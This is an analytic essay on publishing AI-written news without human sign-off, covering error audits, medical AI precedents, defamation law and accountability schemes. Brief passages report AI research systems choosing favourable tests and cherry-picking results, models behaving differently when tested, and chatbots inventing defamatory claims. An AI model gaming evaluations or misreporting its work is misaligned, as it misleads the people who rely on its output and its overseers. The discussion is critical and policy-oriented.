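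The Danish X-ray study shows why the severity of errors also needs a blind comparison. Researchers collected X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals, and a specialist graded the missed findings without knowing whether the AI tool or the original radiologist had missed them. When the researchers set the AI to miss the same number of abnormal X-rays as the radiologists, it had critical misses in 2.2% of cases and the radiologists in 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Counting the misses without grading them would not have revealed this difference. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks the radiologists did better because they knew why each patient needed an X-ray. At more cautious settings, the AI had fewer critical misses than the radiologists.

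If auditors use an AI checker, they have to calibrate it separately for human and machine stories. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one shared calibration can bias a comparison. For example, both kinds of story might have a true error rate of 3%, but the checker might raise false alarms on 2% of sound machine stories and 4% of sound human ones, because it is less used to the way reporters write. An operator who applied the machine calibration to both would correctly estimate a 3% error rate for the machine but get 5.5% for the reporters.

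Even a modest comparison requires many stories. If people and machines both make significant errors in 3% of stories, the operator needs about 900 stories from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the machine's error rate is less than two percentage points higher than the human rate. For a margin of one point, it needs about 3,600 from each. A reporter who writes two stories a day would need 450 working days to write 900. Newsrooms that already cover these meetings could supply their published stories instead. This would cost less, and the reporters would not have taken extra care because of the trial.

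### When an old audit no longer applies

An audit covers one system doing one kind of work with the sources it had at the time. If the operator switches to a new model every month, the outlet publishes only about 3,000 stories with each one. Auditors would have to check every story to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and by the time they finished, the operator would have replaced the model.

The operator can save some effort by running a new model on meetings that auditors have already studied and checking only the claims that changed. This will reveal many new faults, but the old meetings become less useful once engineers have adjusted the system to do well on them, so the operator also needs to check fresh stories. The operator should treat a changed prompt or transcription service as a new version, since either can introduce errors.

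A change in the mix of subjects can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the system makes a critical error in 1 of 2,000 council stories and 1 of 50 court stories. With 95 council stories and five court stories a day, the outlet publishes about one critical error a week. With 70 council stories and 30 court stories, it publishes more than four a week.

If the mix of subjects an AI writes about changes, an overall error rate measured before the change can't show whether its work has become less reliable. Auditors should therefore report the error rate for each subject separately, which requires a full sample for each.

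A random sample predicts future errors only if future stories resemble past ones, but someone who wants to plant a lie will look for cases where the system fails. A weakness that affects 1 ordinary story in 10,000 could work every time for someone who has found it. Li and colleagues can adjust their method for a known change in the mix of tasks, but nobody can predict what mix an attacker will choose. The operator therefore needs a separate test in which outsiders try to get false stories published, and should report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

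### Fewer errors per story, more errors in total

An outlet can become more accurate and still publish more errors. If a newspaper publishes ten stories a day and 2% contain a significant error, it publishes about 73 errors a year. If an automated outlet halves the error rate to 1% but publishes 100 stories a day, it publishes 365, five times as many. To keep the total at 73, the automated outlet would have to cut the rate to 0.2%.

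The error rate and the total number of errors matter to different people. A reader who opens one story cares about the chance that it is wrong, and is better off with the automated outlet. A town also gains from accurate reports of meetings that nobody would otherwise have covered. But the accuracy of the other 99 stories doesn't help a person whom one story falsely accuses, and five times as many errors can mean five times as many people falsely accused. The total also determines how many corrections the outlet must handle. An operator should publish both figures and expand only as fast as it can deal with the errors.

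### How laboratories release results without review

For years, medical laboratories have released some results without human review, a practice called autoverification. Software checks each result against a set of rules, releases the ones that pass and sends the rest to a person.

Some of the rules flag implausible combinations of results. Very high potassium with low calcium, for example, can mean that an additive from the wrong collection tube has contaminated the blood. Other rules compare a result with the same patient's earlier ones. In the Turkish laboratory, the software also stops all automatic release if the analyser has produced no quality-control result within 24 hours. An AI newsroom could copy this by running a story with known errors through its checks every day and halting publication if the checks miss any.

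Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe how a Beijing hospital introduced such a system in stages:

1. Engineers tested it on 503 simulated cases. It released the 196 normal ones and held back the other 307, as they intended.
2. The laboratory tried it under real working conditions for five days, during which 4,540 of 5,913 specimens passed. Two senior technologists reviewed a random sample of 151 of these and would have released them all.
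3. In three months of routine use, the system released 43,224 of 57,488 specimens, or 75.2%.
4. Staff then relaxed some limits that had proved too strict. The share rose to 77.8%, and the median time to a result was 89 minutes, down from 122 before.

By the rule of three, 151 results without an error rule out only error rates above about 2%, so as many as 90 of the 4,540 releases in the trial could have been mistakes. The sample alone was weak evidence, though the hospital had other grounds for confidence because its rules came from more than a million earlier results and from specialists' knowledge of how thyroid hormones behave.

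A newsroom could follow the same stages, first testing the system on old meetings and then running it alongside its editors before releasing anything unreviewed. The rules are harder to copy because a laboratory releases ordinary results and holds back surprising ones, whereas surprising events are often what make a story worth publishing. An outlet that held back everything unusual would publish reports of routine votes without review and leave people to check the rest. That would still save work, but it falls far short of publishing a whole newspaper without review.

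### Chest X-rays

Automatic reporting of normal chest X-rays is a closer comparison, because the AI has to interpret an image rather than just apply rules to numbers. The software clears the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest for radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that one product, ChestLink, has European certification for this use. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) says the practice is currently illegal in the United Kingdom because a human operator must sign the final report.

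In a silent trial, software makes its decisions in the background, and doctors work as usual without acting on them. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial by British researchers at five hospital sites, covering 63,083 X-rays. The AI classed 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal. Experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

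Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 out of 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still have read the 80% that the AI called abnormal. The 31 misses were among the 12,422 X-rays that might have gone unread, a rate of about 1 in 400. An outlet that reviews only flagged stories could make its error rate look better in the same way, by including the stories people had checked in the total. The review also covered only disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, so it could not reveal a tumour that both had missed.

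Results vary widely between studies. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) combined 11 studies and found that the AI systems caught 97.8% of abnormal X-rays overall. They conclude that the technology is ready for use, although only two of the studies followed new patients as they arrived. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the AI was right 99.9% of the time but missed a third of the abnormal ones. Abnormal X-rays were so rare there that a program that called every X-ray normal would have been right 99.7% of the time. An operator whose checks block few stories should therefore report what share of faulty stories the checks stop, as well as how accurate the published stories are.

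Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous tool for reading X-rays should at least meet the professional standards for people who do the same work, and that radiologists should keep checking a random selection of the images it calls normal. They warn that performance can drift as patients and equipment change, and that people report few of the faults they notice in medical devices. Both proposals would suit a newsroom, where complaints also reveal only a small share of errors.

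The X-ray precedent differs from news in other ways. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient was ill, with a scan or by waiting, but a disputed account of a private conversation may never be settled. Many more people have a reason to fool a newspaper than an X-ray system. Automation also doesn't create more X-rays, so a hospital that lowers its error rate will usually make fewer errors in total, whereas a publisher may print so many more articles that its total errors rise. And a patient whose X-ray is wrongly reported as normal still has a doctor who knows their symptoms and can order another test, while a person named in a false story may not hear of it until others have read it.

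## Who would answer for errors if nobody signs each item?

Even an outlet with a very low error rate will eventually publish something false about someone. With per-item sign-off, that person can first go to whoever approved the story. If nobody approved it, they need to know who else has to explain the mistake, correct it and pay for the damage.

### Two ways for blame to go wrong

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen and controlled it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict everything it will do, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold them responsible. The machine cannot take responsibility either, so nobody is left to answer for the outcome.

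The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had unreliable speed readings and little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, but public discussion concentrated on their errors.

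A publisher could create a moral crumple zone by hiring an editor to approve 200 machine-written stories a shift. When one turns out to be libellous, the publisher dismisses the editor, hires another and keeps the same system.

The main alternative is for the operator to answer for every item, whether or not anyone has read it. The operator can foresee that a system writing thousands of stories will get some of them badly wrong, even if it can't foresee that the system will accuse a particular person of theft on a particular day, and it chooses to publish them unread. Employers already have to pay for many of their employees' mistakes without having foreseen each one. Part of Matthias's gap remains, because perhaps nobody deserves blame if the operator took every sensible precaution. But the person harmed can still get an explanation, a correction and compensation, since none of these requires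 finding someone to blame.

### A false accusation

Suppose an auditor tells a council meeting that Anna Keller, a former treasurer, reported the theft of €40,000. A news site that publishes without human review runs a story saying that the council has reported Keller for the theft. Her name, the sum and the word "reported" all match the transcript, so the site's automated check passes the story. By the time Keller sees it, a company has withdrawn its job offer to her.

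An engineer can explain the error by comparing the transcript, the draft and the record of checks, and will probably find that the model reversed the meaning of a sentence. The operator can then withdraw the story within minutes. Correcting it takes longer, because copies may survive in search results and on other automated sites that used it as a source. The operator has to contact those sites and tell its own readers that Keller was the person who reported the theft.

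The operator is also the obvious party to compensate Keller. If it rents its model from a larger company, it can try to recover some of the money from that company, but Keller shouldn't have to work out whose software failed before she is paid. Changing the system is harder, because only the model's developer can retrain the model. The operator can still search its archive for similar mistakes, add a test that articles correctly state who did what to whom, or stop covering thefts.

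An operator can do nearly all of this without having read the story before it appeared. An editor who had only clicked "approve" could do much less, having no money to pay Keller and no authority to change the software. But Keller must be able to find the operator, and the operator must have kept its records and have enough money to pay.

### Fault when nobody read the story

Defamation law lets people sue over damage to their reputation, but in the United States they generally have to show that the publisher was at fault as well as that the statement was false. A private person usually has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

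When a story accuses a public figure, it can be legally safer for nobody to read it before publication, because actual malice is then especially hard to prove. In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explains that a public figure who sues an organisation must eventually prove malice in the individuals responsible for the publication. An editor who publishes an accusation despite doubting it may have acted with malice, but an operator who never saw it can truthfully say that they had no doubts.

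A similar difficulty helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist never published the claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes. The court also found no negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent things, but according to Adams's summary of the ruling, he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

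Google relied on the Walters ruling when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. He sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools generated about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor. Google does not contend that the statements were true. Starbuck says Google's legal department received two letters from him before the first statement appeared. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. If the letters identified these claims and reached the people in charge of the AI's output, and those people did nothing, a court could treat this as evidence of actual malice.

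The Delaware ruling means only that Starbuck's claim could succeed, and he will eventually need clear and convincing evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his strangest allegation, that Google's AI generated an admission that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Adams let the allegation stand because judges must assume at this stage that the facts a plaintiff alleges are true. The admission is weak evidence, because a chatbot can generate a false account of its own design as easily as a false criminal conviction.

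Other claimants also say errors continued after they complained. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews still contained false claims about him in late September 2026. An earlier claim was that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of his case proceed that month.

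A complaint can matter more legally than the original mistake, because once it arrives, somebody at the company may know that the published claim is false. This gives operators a reason to let an AI agent handle every complaint, so that no person finds out. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, but the claimant would have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. An operator that wants to be answerable should send every allegation of defamation to a named person.

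### Private claimants and disclaimers

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has an easier case to make. It says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and says another customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of the false claims. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and can point to specific losses.

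In a negligence case against the site that accused Keller, the two sides would argue about how the operator had built and tested its system. Her lawyers would ask whether the operator had tested it on accusations of crime, how often it confused the accuser with the accused, and why no person reviewed such stories. The operator's audits could help either side, which might discourage some operators from auditing unless courts also treat failing to audit as careless.

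Disclaimers would probably help a newspaper less than a chatbot company. *Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact. A newspaper that made this argument would have to claim that reasonable readers don't take its news as fact.

A court in Munich rejected a similar defence from Google, which argued that users could check the links. Two local publishers had found AI Overviews that linked them to scams, and PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a similar answer appeared even after they sent Google a formal warning. Connor reports that the judges treated the overview as a statement in its own right and ordered Google to stop making the false claims. UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes the order as a temporary injunction,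 and Google said it would appeal. German law allows such orders without proof of fault, but normally requires fault for damages. An order like this would get the story about Keller taken down, but it wouldn't provide compensation for the lost job.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm it causes however careful it has been.

| Standard | What the claimant must show about fault | Effect when nobody read the story |
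|---|---|---|
| Actual malice | Someone responsible knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded its truth | Very hard to prove before a complaint, easier afterwards |
| Negligence | The operator failed to take reasonable care | The case depends on how the operator tested and checked its system |
| Strict liability | Nothing | The operator pays if the story is false and defamatory |

English defamation law is fairly close to strict liability. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, although the publisher can defend itself by showing that the story was true, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The publisher would have trouble showing that it held this belief if none of its staff had seen the story.

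The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much an operator spends on checking and how much it publishes. An outlet that publishes 36,500 stories a year and falsely accuses someone in 1 story in 10,000 would cause expected damage of €5 a story, or €182,500 a year, if each false accusation did €50,000 of damage. A checker that costs €1 a story and catches 80% of the false accusations would be worth buying, because it would prevent an expected €4 of damage per story.

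The remaining €1 a story comes to €36,500 a year, which the operator pays under strict liability. Under negligence, a court may decide that an operator with such a good checker took reasonable care. In that case the people it accused bear the loss, and if the outlet doubles its output, their losses double while the operator still owes nothing. Strict liability suits automated publishing better in this respect, because it makes the operator pay for the extra errors that come with volume.

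The strongest objection is that strict liability also deters true accusations. A small site might earn a few euros from a story about a corrupt official, while the public gains far more. If the site risks €50,000 whenever a well-researched story turns out to be wrong, it may drop the subject. For this reason, American constitutional law largely rules out liability without fault for news on matters of public concern. A legislature elsewhere could limit strict liability to stories that nobody reviewed. But publishers would then have another reason to hire an editor who approves everything.

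### The EU's new product rules

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to new products. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It will not help most people whose reputation suffers, because it covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but does not list damage to reputation. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is also not enough for a claim.

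Personal injury does include medically recognised psychological harm. If the accusation made Keller clinically depressed, she might try to sue the developer of the AI system. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a painful reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

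Keller would therefore have to rely on national defamation law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove fault.

### Finding the operator and the evidence

At a minimum, a signature tells people whom to contact. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose an identifier that would do this for AI systems that write scientific papers. They model it on ORCID, a registry that gives human researchers permanent numbers. Each record would list the AI system, its model and version, and at least one human operator, who would have to log in with an ORCID account to create the record. If a paper turned out to contain invented data, anyone could look up the person responsible. An early prototype is online.

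Vidal and Monperrus had earlier helped create an AI author called Rachel, which published more than a dozen papers and was invited by a journal editor to review someone else's. They also cite Diomidis Spinellis, a researcher who found an AI-generated article published under his name.

The identifier could fail in several ways. ORCID can accept a confirmed email address as proof that a user is human, so an invented person could vouch for an AI system. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that journals could use the identifier to reject AI papers automatically, which would give operators a good reason not to register. Each operator would also decide whether a new model needs a new identifier, so one identifier might cover several systems of very different quality. Identifying the operator also wouldn't help Keller much if it is a company with only €500 in the bank.

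Readers can use preserved logs to answer some of the questions they would otherwise ask an author. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that we accept colleagues' imperfect explanations partly because they risk their reputations if they mislead us. That pressure doesn't work on agents, so Mo wants software to record their work automatically, including prompts, outputs, model versions and the evidence for each conclusion. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI research systems in which Luo and colleagues found faults such as choosing favourable tests and selecting results after the fact. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and detecting them required the logs and code.

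Logs don't make anyone careful, and an operator that controls its own logs can delete embarrassing entries. It could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside archive, which would expose later changes but not entries that were false from the start. Somebody also has to read the logs. Mo proposes that people inspect random samples, flagged items and high-stakes claims, and that a particular human be responsible for verifying each AI contribution. A person with thousands of contributions to verify would be in the same position as the editor with 200 stories a shift.

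### Replies with a deadline

With a legal right of reply, people don't have to depend on a sympathetic editor. French law, for example, lets someone named on a news site demand that it publish their response, normally within three days. An automated outlet could act faster, and Redazione Zero already promises to answer complaints within 48 hours.

But a reply would only put Keller's denial next to the accusation, and readers would have to choose between them. She would also have to know that the story existed. In 1974, the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised, so American outlets would probably have to offer a right of reply voluntarily.

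A deadline also achieves nothing if the operator has stopped answering. The site could automatically hide a disputed story if no person responds in time. That would protect Keller from an absent operator, but would also let a corrupt official hide a true story by complaining while the operator was on holiday. Limiting the rule to accusations against private individuals would reduce this risk.

### Insurance for operators without money

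Compulsory insurance would cover damages that a small operator couldn't pay. It could also encourage checking. In the earlier example, a good checker cut the expected damage from €182,500 a year to €36,500, so an insurer that understood the risk could charge a much lower premium to an outlet that used one.

Insurers might struggle to set that premium, because few outlets have reliable error rates and a new model can make old figures useless. If one fault produced 30 false accusations in a day, the claims would come to €1.5 million, perhaps more than the policy covered. The insurer might also refuse to pay if the operator had ignored warnings, and victims are most likely to need the money in those cases.

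Car insurance is a partial model for compensating people harmed by operators who disappear. In the EU, people injured in a road accident can claim directly from the driver's insurer, and national funds compensate the victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers. A levy on AI publishers could pay for a similar fund. Responsible operators would then pay for the harm done by anonymous ones and might reasonably object.

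The more serious objection is that nobody could publish without finding an insurer. A company could silence an outlet by threatening so many lawsuits that its premium became unaffordable. A state that required insurance of every publisher would in effect be licensing the press. It would be less dangerous if search engines, advertisers or press associations asked for proof of insurance before dealing with an unreviewed outlet, since an uninsured one could still publish.

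### Audits and suspension

Outside audits can replace some of an editor's scepticism, and they can find recurring faults that nobody has complained about. They do little for Keller, because her story may not be in the sample. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays may also be lenient to keep the work. A press association could collect the fees and assign auditors at random.

Suspending an operator replaces the threat of dismissal. An operator that has to stop publishing loses income and readers, whereas punishing the software would be pointless. arXiv's one-year suspensions work similarly for authors. Governments have less freedom to suspend publishers. In 1931 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let courts close newspapers they considered malicious, scandalous and defamatory. Search engines and advertising networks can more easily stop dealing with an outlet, although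 they may have commercial or political reasons for doing so.

A suspended operator could reopen under another name the next day with the same software. A verified identifier would make this harder to hide, but only if search engines and advertisers refused to deal with outlets without one.

Readers could also be given control. In *The AI Newsroom*, Frazier suggests cooperatives to make AI-based newsrooms more accountable. If residents owned their local site, they could vote to replace its operator without involving the state. But members who like the coverage may not care enough about the one person it has wronged.

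### Who pays for the checking?

All these arrangements depend on people having time to check claims, and easily generated text uses up that time. Ma points out that an author writes a paper once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to work out again which evidence supports which claim. A field can keep up only while the total work of checking its papers stays within what its members can manage. FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours. If three reviewers spent five hours each on every paper, the reviews would take 2,490 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person.

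Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because a better system lets one person produce many more papers that each need checking, and careless authors can always use a worse system. The point about careless authors is convincing, but the point about checking is less so, because software that looks up references or reruns code can also work through thousands of papers. The work is much harder to reduce when a check needs an expert's judgement.

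Ma proposes moving some of the work back to authors by having them publish a blueprint, a diagram of the argument, alongside each paper. The diagram shows claims, evidence and assumptions as separate points, and labelled links show which support or contradict one another. Software can warn that an author has marked a claim as supported when nothing in the diagram supports it, and a reviewer can attach an objection to one claim without reconstructing the whole argument. If a blueprint took ten hours to make and saved each checker two, it would save time overall once more than five people had checked the paper.

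An AI agent could make the blueprint in minutes, sparing honest authors the effort. But then a blueprint would no longer show that anyone had taken trouble over the paper, and Ma accepts that people could generate plausible fakes. A false link between a claim and its evidence should still be easier to spot in a diagram than in ten pages of prose. Researchers have not yet shown whether blueprints save checkers time, and journals might require them without making reviewers' work much lighter.

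With blueprints, unpaid reviewers would still have to do the checking. A journal could instead ask for a $300 deposit with each machine-written paper, return it if the paper accurately described the work, and otherwise use it to pay the reviewers. An operator submitting 166 papers would have to deposit $49,800. The deposit would burden a doctoral student much more than a company, so the journal could waive it for each person's first few papers.

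The person a news story harms often does the checking. Keller would have to find the recording, locate the auditor's words and persuade the site that its story had reversed them. Operators could pay people a fixed sum for each complaint that proves right. That would compensate them for their time and encourage people to report errors they would otherwise let pass.

### Jobs that may need a person

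Frazier argues that when newsrooms decide which jobs to automate, they should consider how much each job depends on human judgement, accountability and public trust, as well as whether people or machines do it better. Protecting a confidential source is a good example. In 2005 Judith Miller, a reporter at The New York Times, spent 85 days in jail because she refused to testify about a source. An AI agent can't go to jail to keep a promise to a source, and a court could order its operator or the model's developer to hand over logs that may contain the source's name.

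Companies can also fight court orders and pay fines, and an operator could run the model on its own computers and delete anything that identified the source. But the logs would then be incomplete, and an auditor could no longer check that the source existed. The simplest solution is for a person to meet the source, keep the name secret and vouch for the information.

People harmed by a false story may also want to confront a person about it. Keller might want someone who could have stopped the story to hear how it harmed her and admit that publishing it was wrong. An agent can write a graceful apology in seconds, but the apology may mean little to her because the agent loses nothing by apologizing.

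The operator can meet Keller, though, and apologise for deciding to publish accusations that nobody had read. That could be more honest than an apology from an editor who had only clicked a button. But someone who runs a thousand sites can't meet everyone they harm and will probably send an employee who had no say in the decision.

Finally, readers sometimes want to know why an outlet made a difficult choice. If a site names a 19-year-old suspect before any charge, an editor can explain what she weighed, and readers can ask whether she would have named a councillor's son. The operator of an unreviewed site can explain the rule it gave the system, but not how it would have weighed this case. In science, people usually choose the goal. Bisht and colleagues give the example of a search for battery materials in which people have already decided to put conductivity ahead of ease of manufacture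 or recycling. Readers can question the people who made that decision, even if they can't usefully question the system about the steps it took afterward.

Editors don't always give their real reasons, and some may think of a justification only after someone objects. People can criticise a written rule before it harms anyone and check whether the site applies it consistently. But nobody can write a rule for a situation they haven't foreseen. If the system can recognise such cases, it should hold them for a person who will make the decision and defend it. The site can still publish routine reports, such as those on council votes, without a person reading each one.
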